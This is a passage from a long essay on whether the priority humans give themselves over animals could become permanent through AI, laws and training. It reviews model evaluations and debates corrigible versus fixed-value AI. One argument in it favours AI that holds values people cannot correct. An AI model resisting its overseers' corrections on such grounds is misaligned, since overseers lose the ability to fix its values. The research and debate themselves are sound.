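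Wilks and Caviola think people probably learn to put humans first as they grow up, and suggest that teenagers absorb the attitude as they find out how society uses animals. But an attitude can appear late without anyone teaching it, as sexual interest does. Older people may also better understand the harm done by a person's death, including the decades of life lost and the effect on the family. And these experiments compared people of different ages rather than following children into adulthood, so some of the gap could be between generations. If so, today's children may keep more of their concern for animals than their parents did.

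The evidence for a generational change is weak. Older adults favoured humans over dogs slightly more than younger adults did in the boat experiments, but age was not significantly linked to scores on the speciesism questionnaire. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* (2025) found, in a sample of about 200, that adolescents were more speciesist than children but adults did not differ significantly from children. That comparison adjusted for people's views on eating animals, which could hide part of the change if growing up makes people more accepting of eating meat and that acceptance makes them more speciesist.

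Better evidence that upbringing matters comes from research on duties to other people. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which children judged whether a bystander has to help a child who is hungry or has fallen. Young children in five countries thought that anyone should help, even a stranger. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents had to. In India and Japan, older children generally kept the wider view, and in Uganda they held it more strongly than younger ones. If culture can determine whether concern for strangers shrinks with age, it might do the same for concern about animals, but most research on children and animals comes from Western countries.

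A learned attitude can be hard to change, since people also learn their native language and seldom lose it. But each generation has to learn the attitude again, and farming may be one of the ways they do. The speciesism study reviews research showing that people tend to play down the suffering of animals they class as food, especially when they expect to eat meat soon. If cultivated meat replaced farms, people would lose a motive for thinking that pigs feel little, and teenagers would no longer get used to slaughterhouses.

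### Is putting humans first a mistake?

None of these experiments can show whether it is right to put humans first. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) distinguish the empirical question of whether species affects people's judgments from the moral question of whether it should.

The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), argues for equal consideration of interests, which means that a given amount of pain matters equally whoever feels it. A slap that makes a baby cry may barely bother a horse, so it is worse to slap the baby. But a blow hard enough to hurt the horse as much would be just as bad. Singer thinks some deaths are worse than others, because a being with plans for the future loses more by dying. He could therefore consistently save an ordinary adult human instead of a dog because the human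 would lose more, but not merely because the human belongs to our species.

People justify putting humans before other animals by saying, for example, that humans can reason or talk. Singer's main objection is that babies can do neither, and some people with severe brain damage never will. Most of us would be horrified by a painful experiment on such a person, yet we allow the same experiment on a monkey with greater abilities. Singer concludes that ability cannot be our real reason for putting humans first, and that species is no better a reason than race.

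The philosopher Bernard Williams agreed that people favour humans for being human, but he saw nothing wrong with it. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that things matter only to someone, not to the universe, and that human ethics has to start from what matters to humans. This does not license cruelty, because humans care about animal suffering. He also denies that the attitude resembles racism. Racists usually feel they need a further claim, such as that the people they despise are stupid, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself.

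Williams imagines benevolent and fair-minded aliens who come to Earth, study us carefully and conclude that the world would be better without us. If some humans were convinced and wanted to help the aliens, he thinks the right response would be to ask, "Which side are you on?" Singer replied that people ask the same thing in ethnic conflicts, where loyalty to one's own side leads to terrible crimes. Who is right depends on whether anyone can judge human interests from a standpoint outside human life. If nobody can, loyalty to humans needs no further defence, but otherwise it needs the same kind of defence as loyalty to a nation.

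Shelly Kagan takes a position between them in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He thinks moral status comes in degrees that depend on a being's mental capacities. A person's headache would then matter more than an equally painful headache in a mouse. Unlike Williams, he bases the ranking on minds, so a chimpanzee with a human mind would count for as much as we do. He also suggests that a human who could have had the mind of a person, but for an accident or disease, may count for more than an animal with the same abilities. Singer objects that a pain is equally bad however clever the being that feels it.

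Ordinary opinion does not match any of these views exactly. In *Humans first*, the typical intelligence of an alien's species made no significant difference to how participants treated it, which counts against one common way of ranking humans above animals. Many thought that members of every species should put their own kind first, a view closer to Williams's.

### A disaster or a safeguard?

If Singer is right, permanently putting humans first would be a disaster. Future societies would keep giving too little weight to animals' pain when it conflicted with people's convenience, and the harm would grow with the number of animals they kept.

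If Williams is right, the same attitude could protect humans. People may soon share the world with AI systems that are more intelligent and far more numerous than they are, and some of those systems might have experiences. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) describes "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get much more well-being than humans from the same resources. Suppose that feeding and housing one person cost as much as running a thousand happy digital minds. A government that gave everyone's interests equal weight would have a strong reason to spend the money on the digital minds, while one that put humans first would still feed and house the person.

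Kagan's view offers humans less protection. If humans count for more than pigs because their minds are more sophisticated, a superintelligence with an even richer mental life might count for more than humans.

The size of the discount also matters, because people can put humans first without ignoring animals. If society gave each farmed animal one hundredth of the weight of a person, the 31 billion farmed land animals alive at any one time would count as much as 310 million people, nearly the population of the United States. Few people would accept that many humans suffering for cheaper chicken. Factory farming depends on something closer to complete indifference, at least towards the animals people eat. Kagan thinks animals count for less than people, yet he regards our treatment of them as a moral horror.

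Humans can be protected from AI without being indifferent to animals. A constitution could guarantee every person food, a home and safety from AI systems, and leave later generations to decide how much animals count. If people are going to make anything permanent, a guarantee like this seems much less risky than a rule that humans always come first, because people could still correct a mistake about animals.

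### Has the moral circle been growing?

Many people who think about the long-run future expect concern for animals to grow on its own. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argues that altruism began with family and tribe, then spread to nations and is now spreading to all of humanity. He thinks reason drives this spread, because people who must justify their conduct to others find it hard to explain why only their own group should count. Kirkland (2022) treats the growth of concern for distant others as an established trend, citing Singer and the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom.

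If moral concern really has been expanding and would have gone on to include animals, locking in today's attitude would stop the expansion before it reached them. But *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* argues that the idea of steady expansion is too simple, because concern for some groups may have shrunk. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues similarly in *The Narrowing Circle* that many past societies felt strong duties to gods and dead ancestors that most people in rich countries no longer feel. Some past societies also held particular animals sacred.

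The history of farming is a harder problem for the optimistic view. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and campaigners founded the world's first animal welfare society there two years later. Since then, many countries have banned bear-baiting and dogfighting, and the European Union has banned the barest cages for hens. Over roughly the same period, farmers learned to raise chickens by the tens of thousands in closed sheds. According to United Nations figures, people killed roughly 8 billion land animals for food in 1961, fewer than three per person, and 88 billion in 2024, nearly eleven per person.

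People may care more about each animal than their great-grandparents did while paying for many more of them to suffer. In that case, opinion polls would show moral progress even though more animals were suffering. This can happen because a ban on bear-baiting costs most voters nothing, whereas a ban on crowded sheds would raise the price of chicken. Chicken also became cheap much faster than people came to care about chickens, and few customers ever see inside a shed.

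People's moral circles might also shrink during the transition to transformative AI. Kirkland found that people who perceive more inequality around them tend to have narrower moral circles, partly because they trust others less. Economists' measures of inequality showed no such link. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that if AI made a few people enormously rich and everyone else felt cheated, concern for animals could be unusually low just when people were making permanent decisions.

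### How the attitude could become permanent

The priority people give humans over other animals should survive the transition to transformative AI more easily than a ban on cultivated meat, because it does not depend on any one law, industry or government. It would not survive a takeover by AI systems with their own aims, which might give humans no more weight than other animals. But if humans keep control, they will have an interest in keeping that priority.

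Suppose a girl asks her AI tutor in 2035 why people eat pigs but not dogs. The company that made the tutor doesn't want to anger parents, so the tutor gives the answer most adults would give. If nobody revises it, her descendants could hear the same answer in 2335, though human teachers have never been that consistent. A tutor that was kinder to animals than most parents are could fix a different attitude just as firmly, so which attitude lasts depends heavily on what today's models have already learned about animals.

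AI designers could have even more influence than teachers. If most future beings are AI systems with preferences that somebody chose, as MacAskill expects, their designers could make them put humans before other animals from the start. They might do this for safety reasons. For example, a company that feared its AI might harm people could train it to put human life above everything else, without anyone there considering what that meant for animals such as pigs. Corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its overseers instead of acting on fixed values of its own, would leave the question open for longer. But the overseers would all be human, so the treatment of animals would still depend on what those humans thought of them.

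### Laws that reserve personhood for humans

Legislatures have begun to write human priority into law. A legal person can hold rights and have someone defend them in court. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River. In 2016 a judge in Argentina ruled that a chimpanzee called Cecilia had legal rights and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled that an elephant called Happy did not have the right to challenge her confinement, but two of its seven judges disagreed.

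A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to nonhuman animals, artificial intelligence, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for a longer list, which includes artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants, the weather, astronomical objects and nonhuman animals. Both laws apply even where other laws provide otherwise.

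Animals in both states are still protected by anti-cruelty laws, which do not depend on personhood, and a later legislature could repeal either statute by an ordinary vote. But the statutes stop a sympathetic judge from making an exception for a chimpanzee, and court cases are one of the few ways to change the law without first persuading a majority. The statutes could also last through neglect, as many of the ballot measures that Freitas-Groff studied did.

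If AI systems enforced such a law exactly as written, it could exclude beings its drafters never considered. Suppose a dying woman has her brain copied into a computer, and the copy remembers her life and wants to keep her house. A court in Utah could not recognise the copy as a legal person if the copy counted as artificial intelligence or an inanimate object. The legislators of 2024 might have intended this result or been horrified by it.

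### The argument over AI welfare

The Idaho and Utah laws deal with AI and animals together, and in 2026 what humans owe to AI became a matter of public dispute. In October, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Like an animal cruelty law, the rule forbids gratuitous abuse but leaves people free to use the models for whatever work they like.

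Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists later that month that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). For example, if a company's AI denied someone medical treatment, the company might try to blame the AI. That risk is a reason to keep humans answerable for what machines do, even if the machines could suffer.

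Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports his second argument, that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This second argument is similar to Williams's worry about the aliens, since both concern what could happen to humans if they stop putting themselves first. The first argument depends instead on suffering, and if AI systems should have no rights because they cannot suffer, then pigs have a better claim to rights than any machine, since pigs can suffer.

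The reason people settle on for excluding AI could therefore matter a great deal for animals. A rule that only conscious beings have interests would exclude today's AI systems, if Suleyman is right, and include every farm animal. A rule that only humans can have rights would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to decide which machines are conscious. Legislators who are frightened of AI may well prefer this simpler rule, which would also exclude pigs and chickens, even if nobody had them in mind.

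## Are AI systems carrying present attitudes to animals forward?

An AI system can come to give little weight to pigs' interests without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a legislature has to vote to deny pigs rights. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, which includes pork recipes, advertisements for leather jackets and occasional arguments against eating pork or wearing leather. Its developer then trains it to give answers that human reviewers or other AI systems approve of. If the reviewers approve of pork recipes that don't mention the pig's welfare, the model will continue to give them.

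The finished model then helps make its successors. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that models do a growing share of AI research, much of it on other models. Models also write training examples and grade answers, and *Assert, don't describe* says they have begun to help write constitutions, the documents that set out how a model should behave.

An attitude can pass from one model to another without the developer noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists, which never mentioned owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different starting points, so a company that built each new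 model from scratch might avoid it. The company could still pass on attitudes by training the new model on text that expresses them, such as the old model's advice about what to eat.

### Indifference as a success

Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, worries that alignment could work as intended and still go badly for animals. In *If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for (wild) animals?* (2026), he argues that if AGI goes well for people, it will most likely be because its makers aligned it with something close to the values of an average person today. Those values permit factory farming, so an AI that gave chickens almost no weight would count as successfully aligned. He therefore calls indifference to animals "a feature rather than a bug" of current alignment work.

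He worries most about wild animals. Cheap cultivated meat might replace farmed chicken even if nobody cared about chickens, but an invention made for another purpose is unlikely to feed starving wild birds.

His argument depends on how one measures an average person's values. About half of Americans told pollsters in 2017 that they would support a ban on factory farming, though nearly all of them buy its products. An AI aligned with what people say would treat animals much better than one aligned with what they buy. Several recent experiments give evidence on whether current models are closer to the first or the second.

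### Tractors in a field of animals

Much of this research comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI to care about animals. Its newest test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), had nine language models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used two units. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

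In one version, the instructions said the models would be scored on crops, teamwork and whether they behaved as a moral agent, without defining "moral". Another version left out morality. The table shows how often the models drove over an animal they met. It omits Claude Sonnet 5, whose reasoning was effectively off in one of the two versions.

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
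|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models could use the controls correctly, since they almost never hit rocks, and hitting one used up fuel and damaged the tractor. When the instructions mentioned morality, Haiku's reasoning was that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would use the fuel to avoid it. When they didn't, its reasoning was that the same pig was an obstacle the tractor could flatten without penalty.

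The models' concern for animals was also easy to weaken. The full instructions included four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. Sonnet 5 ran over 18% of the animals it met when given those lines and about 3% without them. For Gemini, the figures were 39% and 4%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect, so the lines seem to have made the models respond as machine operators would. Turning off Haiku's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of animals it ran over from 4.5% to 94.3%, even when morality was mentioned.

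Even when morality was mentioned, all nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. Boars, for example, died more often than pigs. If the direction of the difference were random for each model, all nine would agree about four times in a thousand. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farm animals partly because they were the farmer's property, which would mean the models are carrying forward an old human attitude.

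How a model drives an imaginary tractor may not show what it would do with a real one. The instructions asked the models to act as though the consequences were real, but also said that the tractor could flatten anything except a rock without penalty, and some models remarked that they were playing a game. A model that drove over imaginary pigs may have done so because it concluded that no pig existed. But that doesn't easily explain why the results in the table were different when the instructions mentioned morality, since the pigs were just as imaginary then.

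### Booking a bullfight

An earlier study, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models the more ordinary job of booking tickets, with tools to search for and buy them. In one scenario, a customer asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. The options included a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five harmless outings such as a flamenco show. Each of the 13 scenarios had four variants that changed the prices, ratings or order of the options, and each model attempted every variant three times.

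A customer who picked at random would have chosen a harmless outing 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so less often. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 chose harmless outings 19% of the time.

Comparing the models' scores with chance may overstate their indifference to animals. The researchers wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to the request, so an agent that followed the request and ignored animal welfare would have scored close to zero. By that standard, Opus's score of 64.7% suggests that something often steered it away from the harmful option. Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* and plan to find out what human travel agents would book.

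The employer's stated values made a large difference here too. When the agent worked for a fictional company that said it cared about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model, and reached 94% for Opus. The company's statement did not list trips to avoid, so the models must already have been able to identify the ones that harm animals.

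The models' choices also varied with the activity. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time. They tended to avoid activities for which animal welfare made up a large share of public discussion, as measured from web searches, news articles and Wikipedia (a rank correlation of 0.58). The total amount of criticism predicted their choices less well. People have criticised marine parks for years, for example, but have written even more about visiting them. The evidence is thin because it covers only 13 activities, but it is what one would expect if models absorb the balance of what people write. If they do, they have inherited the state of several public arguments at a particular time.

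### What models say when somebody asks

Models usually sound kinder in conversation. CaML also runs CompassionBench, a public ranking based largely on a set of questions now called ANIMA. A model might be asked how to build a chicken coop, and an AI judge then scores its answer on 13 points, such as whether it considers the chickens' interests and whether it offers a less harmful alternative. In Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, CaML's researchers report that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, though its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had ranked last. Most models did worse when concern for animals conflicted with a religious or cultural practice, or when the question was not in English.

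The scores are hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)* tested one model, Qwen3-32B, by telling it in one run to answer as a follower of Descartes, who thought animals were machines without minds, and in another as an opponent of speciesism. The scores ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84 on a 0-to-1 scale. Without either instruction the model scored 0.79, close to the top, though it often recommended leather and meat without considering the animals. The test ranked the versions correctly, so it can show which of two models is more considerate of animals, but not whether either is considerate enough.

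The engineer first told the model that it was a speciesist, and its responses then showed slightly more concern for animals. The word itself seems to have prompted it to recognize an ethical question, much as the mention of morality did for the tractor drivers.

ANIMA replaced an earlier test, AnimalHarmBench. According to *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, the earlier test penalized answers that could help someone break the law, including by rescuing animals, but treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. A developer who trained models to do well on it would have taught them that whatever the law now allows is acceptable, which could have carried present attitudes to animals forward.

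*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison between models and people. It found that models could recognise a speciesist statement but often treated it as morally acceptable, especially if it was about farmed animals. The models agreed with such statements slightly less than people do, but were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. When a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for the human, whereas most people in the experiments on human priority still chose the human.

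If that last result holds up, models seem to rank beings by their mental abilities rather than simply copying the priority people give to humans. This is closer to Kagan's view than to Williams's. In practice it makes little difference to a pig, which has lesser mental abilities than a typical human and so ranks lower on Kagan's view too.

In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that several kinds of AI system, including image recognition, had learned human biases against certain animals. Models have since become far better at discussing animal ethics, but the travel and tractor experiments suggest that this has changed their actions much less, unless someone reminds them to consider animals. Similarly, many tourists say in surveys that they care about animals but still pay for elephant rides.

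The tests also rank the models differently on kindness to animals. Of the four models given both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test. An AI that reliably valued animals would presumably have done well on both. Current models seem to have habits that different situations bring out, and these are hard to describe as locked-in values.

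### What developers tell their models

Until recently, hardly anyone who wrote rules for AI mentioned animals. As Eckerström Liedholm recounts, Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse reviewed about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI and found two that explicitly mentioned animal welfare. They also examined roughly 70 university courses on AI or computer ethics. None discussed AI's effects on animals, though one covered wildlife preservation.

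Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026, now lists the welfare of animals and other sentient beings among the considerations for Claude to weigh when a request might do harm. The list has more than a dozen entries, in no particular order and without weights. A model could follow it faithfully and still conclude that a customer's wish to see a bullfight outweighs the bull's welfare.

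CaML's researchers think the new clause explains why Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. It may have helped, but the two models differ in many other ways, and a single line in a long document would need an unusually large effect to move a model from last place to first. Claude Sonnet 5 came out after the clause was added, yet it ran over 99% of the animals in the tractor test when the instructions didn't mention morality and its reasoning was effectively off.

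OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on not preaching. In one example from its 2025 text, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The model should call this a personal decision and explain the advantages of each, without declaring that adoption is better. Such restraint is reasonable because a company whose model advises hundreds of millions of people could otherwise push them all towards its own opinions. But it also favours whatever people already do. If a user asks for a chicken recipe and the model just gives one, nothing in the conversation will prompt the user to consider the chicken's interests.

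Regulators have gone a little further than most developers. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions risks to "non-human welfare" among the examples that companies should consider. But every company covered by the code's safety chapter must assess four risks, none of which is about animals: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

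### How easily could a developer change the attitude?

Developers could probably make models more considerate of animals with little effort. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Compassion in Machine Learning*, wrote artificial documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes and with the character of an AI assistant. They report that training a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) on 3,000 of these documents raised its score on the animal questions from 0.555 to 0.723. That is a large improvement, given that extreme instructions moved another model's score on the same test only from 0.56 to 0.84.

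Training a model to show concern for animals need not make it bring them up where they are irrelevant. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on ordinary questions about food, clothing, pets and pest control, with answers that took animals seriously. The models then showed more concern on 200 new questions about animals. When asked to set up software for a programming project, they gave normal technical answers without mentioning animals.

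This counts against the idea that present attitudes are already stuck in AI systems. If 3,000 documents can make a model kinder to animals, a few thousand others could presumably make it harsher, and the next developer could quickly reverse either change. The attitude is easy to change as long as somebody is willing and able to change it, but it would persist if the people who train models saw no reason to do so.

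### When users and models learn from each other

Users might also stop giving developers a reason to change their models' attitudes to animals. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues suggest that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from what those people write. They suggest that each cycle makes everyone more confident in those beliefs, even though nobody has learned anything new.

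Their mathematical model has *N* − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step everyone gets a little fresh evidence and also takes account of what others believe. People give the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and the AI gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*₂. When the AI's confidence has passed through all the people and come back, it has been multiplied by

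(*N* − 1) *λ*₁ *λ*₂.

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and the group gradually learns the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the evidence soon has almost no effect. The group then stays close to whatever it believed early on, even if that was wrong.

Suppose a million people each give the AI's opinion a weight of 0.1. If the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of only 0.00001, the product of the two weights and the number of people reaches 1. Even slight trust can therefore cause trouble when many people consult the same system. The underlying mistake is double counting, since people treat the AI as an independent source when it is partly repeating their own opinions.

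Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the users, and the group's beliefs became less diverse. In real conversations with ChatGPT, they found that the variety of ideas dropped suddenly and stayed lower after OpenAI released new versions of its models.

The conversations are weak evidence for the hypothesis. They came from people who agreed to share what they wrote in exchange for free access to the chatbot, and the mix of people or tasks may have changed when a new version arrived. People can also write about fewer subjects without holding fewer opinions. A drop within days of a release is too quick for the full loop, in which a model has to learn from its users before it influences them again. The study also did not cover animals.

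The mathematical model assumes that evidence about the right answer keeps arriving, so it fits questions such as the boiling point of a liquid better than moral ones. Biologists provide evidence about what pigs feel, but no experiment will reveal how much a pig's pain matters. If users' and models' answers to that question converged, little except argument could correct them. The loop does not inherently favor today's majority view, so if models came to express slightly more concern for animals than their users do, it could entrench that attitude instead.

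### Why today's models may matter less than they seem to

Vaintrob and West doubt that anyone can shape the distant future by adjusting the models of the 2020s. Future systems may learn by methods that don't involve constitutions or benchmarks. Companies may also undo a change that annoys their customers, such as a refusal to explain how to cook veal. Changes could persist if developers kept copying old documents into new training methods, or kept using old models to produce training data, but Vaintrob and West consider both routes fragile.

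They also think competition could matter more than any AI system's values. A farmer who loves hens still has to sell eggs at the market price, so making farmers more compassionate would do little for hens while cages remained cheaper. If AI systems ran the farms, the same pressure would favour systems that ignored the hens' welfare.

The competitive pressure depends on how many resources it takes to spare animals. In the tractor test, GPT-5.6 Terra brought in more corn than any other model and killed only three animals in 712 encounters, because going around them used little fuel. The share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 17% when a detour used one unit of fuel to 39% when it used eight. Competition would therefore do most to remove concern for animals where acting on it is expensive, as in a chicken shed, and might not affect it elsewhere.

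Vaintrob and West also warn that crude pro-animal values in AI systems could preserve animal farming. Suppose developers in 2028 train their models to believe that every hen should have a perch, a nest and room to spread her wings. By 2050 nobody needs eggs from hens, and the farms would ordinarily close. But the AI systems that run them keep a billion hens in approved barns because they believe hens are owed that life. Vaintrob and West prefer to give AI systems general values rather than specific ones about hens, and they think that even good values might do harm if they interrupted a wider improvement in people's moral reasoning.

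Eckerström Liedholm instead fears that an AI that added up every animal's welfare might conclude that humans hardly matter next to copepods, tiny crustaceans that live in the sea in immense numbers. He would therefore rather developers keep to open-ended guidance, like the line in Claude's constitution, than build in a strong commitment to animals, so that values have room to improve.

### Who could change an AI's mind?

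How much an AI's treatment of animals can change depends on whether the AI is corrigible. If it is, its overseers can change how it treats animals whenever they change their minds. An AI with fixed values of its own refuses orders it thinks are wrong, which might include an order to care more or less about animals. Anthropic's constitution combines the two approaches for now, giving Claude values but asking it not to undermine people's efforts to correct it, even when it disagrees.

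In *Which is better for sentient beings* (2026), Michael Dickens compares designs for a superintelligence, assuming its makers manage to align it. He thinks animals would fare best under an AI fixed to the values people would reach if they knew more and thought for longer. He gives this design a better than 75% chance of going well for animals and other nonhuman minds. He gives a corrigible AI a better than 60% chance, because it gives people time to think but leaves them with all their biases. An AI fixed to its makers' current values ranks last. He expects even that future to contain more good than bad, but thinks the makers would probably give humans far too much weight, and that nobody could correct this afterwards.

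A developer could also fix a few basic principles and leave the AI correctable about everything else. Dickens thinks this is probably better than fixing everything, though it still locks in the principles. If one principle were that human life comes first, its exact wording could decide how the AI treats animals for as long as it runs.

Participants in an online discussion during the EA Forum's debate week disagreed about whether to prefer corrigible AI (Tremlett, 2026, *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*). Toby Tremlett leaned towards it because he thinks our present values are likely to be wrong and wants more time to improve them. Alistair Stewart, of the Center for Reducing Suffering, pointed out that somebody has to give a corrigible AI its orders. He has the impression that Anthropic's staff are much more likely to care about animals than the general public is. If so, animals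 might do better under an AI with values chosen by Anthropic than under one that obeyed whoever controlled it. He also worried that those in control might use a corrigible AI to prevent anyone from ever giving it better values.

Tremlett granted that concentrated power could change his mind. He suggested that an AI that has learned its values from human language is at least slightly democratic, since everyone who writes has helped to shape them. Animals can't write, so they have no such influence, and the travel test shows how uneven it can be among people who do. Those who wrote about captive dolphins seem to have had some effect on the models' bookings, while those who objected to camel rides had almost none.

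Stewart's argument would be less attractive if a different company built transformative AI first. Animal advocates who want AI to have fixed values are betting on which developer will be first, and on its staff still holding the same views when they choose those values. Corrigible AI avoids that bet, but it does nothing for animals in the meantime. A corrigible AI driving a tractor would run over the pig if the farmer didn't mind. Also, only the people who give a corrigible AI its orders can change the attitudes it acts on. If those people answered to voters, a campaign for animals could still succeed a century later, but if they were a few executives who no longer aged, campaigners might have to persuade the same people who had turned them down a hundred years before.

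## Would wild nature be kept as it is, managed for animals' welfare, or spread to other planets?

Whoever gives orders to advanced AI will also have to decide what it should do about wild animals, which far outnumber those on farms. People have never been able to do much about hunger, disease and predators in the wild, so they have rarely had to defend leaving wild animals alone. They might have to defend it if AI makes it possible to intervene.

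Two views lead to different answers. Conservationism, as used here, is the view that people should preserve species, ecosystems and natural processes, whatever the welfare of the individual animals in them. Welfarism about wild animals is the view that people should judge wild systems by how well the individual animals in them fare, and change those systems on that basis where possible.

### Species or individual animals

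In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé, a founder of conservation biology, listed the values he thought the field rested on. He held that the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution are good, and that living things have value apart from their use to people. He admitted that nobody could prove any of this. He deliberately left out animal welfare, because he thought evolution in nature could not proceed without the suffering that hunger, disease and predation cause. In his view, a biologist who sees an abandoned fledgling should therefore regard it as part of natural selection.

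The philosopher J. Baird Callicott (1980), in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair*, had already made this distinction more sharply. He built on the forester Aldo Leopold, who thought an act was right if it tended to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community, meaning the land and everything that lives on it. On this view, the good of the community determines what each member is worth. A deer becomes less precious as deer become more common, and a honey bee can matter more than a rabbit because the rest of nature depends on it more. Callicott thought animals in laboratories and on factory farms suffer no more than wild animals do from cold, hunger and predators. He condemned factory farming anyway, because it turns living things into machinery.

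In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* (1984), Mark Sagoff argued that anyone who takes animal suffering as seriously as Peter Singer does must want to relieve it in the wild, where most of it occurs. He suggested feeding wild animals surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heating their dens, and turning national parks into farms. He expected environmentalists to find these proposals absurd, but said a consistent animal liberationist would have to take them seriously.

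In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of how well animals live, and suggested that lower birth rates could one day greatly reduce their suffering. He opposed trying this soon, because people knew too little about ecosystems. Several philosophers have since developed the view. Oscar Horta argues that most people have an idyllic picture of nature. In *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2023), Catia Faria argues that natural causes don't excuse abandoning animals, since we would help people hurt by a drought or disease that nobody had caused. Kyle Johannsen's *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020) defends a collective duty to look for safe ways to intervene, including gene editing.

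The two views often recommend the same thing. In 2016 a fly whose maggots eat living flesh infested the endangered Key deer of Florida, and the government stopped the outbreak by releasing millions of sterile flies. This saved the population and spared many individual deer a horrible death. Callicott himself wrote in 1988 that the two camps would be wiser to unite against the forces destroying the nonhuman world than to keep squabbling. Dale Jamieson's *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic* (1997) also points out that the two camps share many enemies.

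This peace may depend on how little anyone can now do to change nature. Mal Graham of Wild Animal Initiative notes that there are few interventions in nature to disagree about. If AI suddenly made many of them possible, the dispute would become much more urgent.

### Bringing back the wolf

In 2020 Colorado's voters approved reintroducing wolves by 50.9% to 49.1%, and the state released the first ten in December 2023. If the wolves breed successfully, that narrow vote could have effects for centuries without anyone enforcing it.

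Conservationists generally want native predators back. After people removed wolves from most of Europe and North America, deer multiplied and ate the bark of young trees, as Roger Dearnaley describes in *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals* (2023). Hunters kept deer numbers down but, unlike wolves, did not change where the deer grazed. Ecologists still disagree about how much returning wolves contribute to a forest's recovery.

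Some welfarists give the opposite advice. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2003 against protecting or reintroducing predators, and in 2010 the philosopher Jeff McMahan hoped for the gradual extinction of predatory species. Both appear in a review of the subject by Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?*. (Groff is Zach Freitas-Groff, who later studied how long narrowly approved policies last.)

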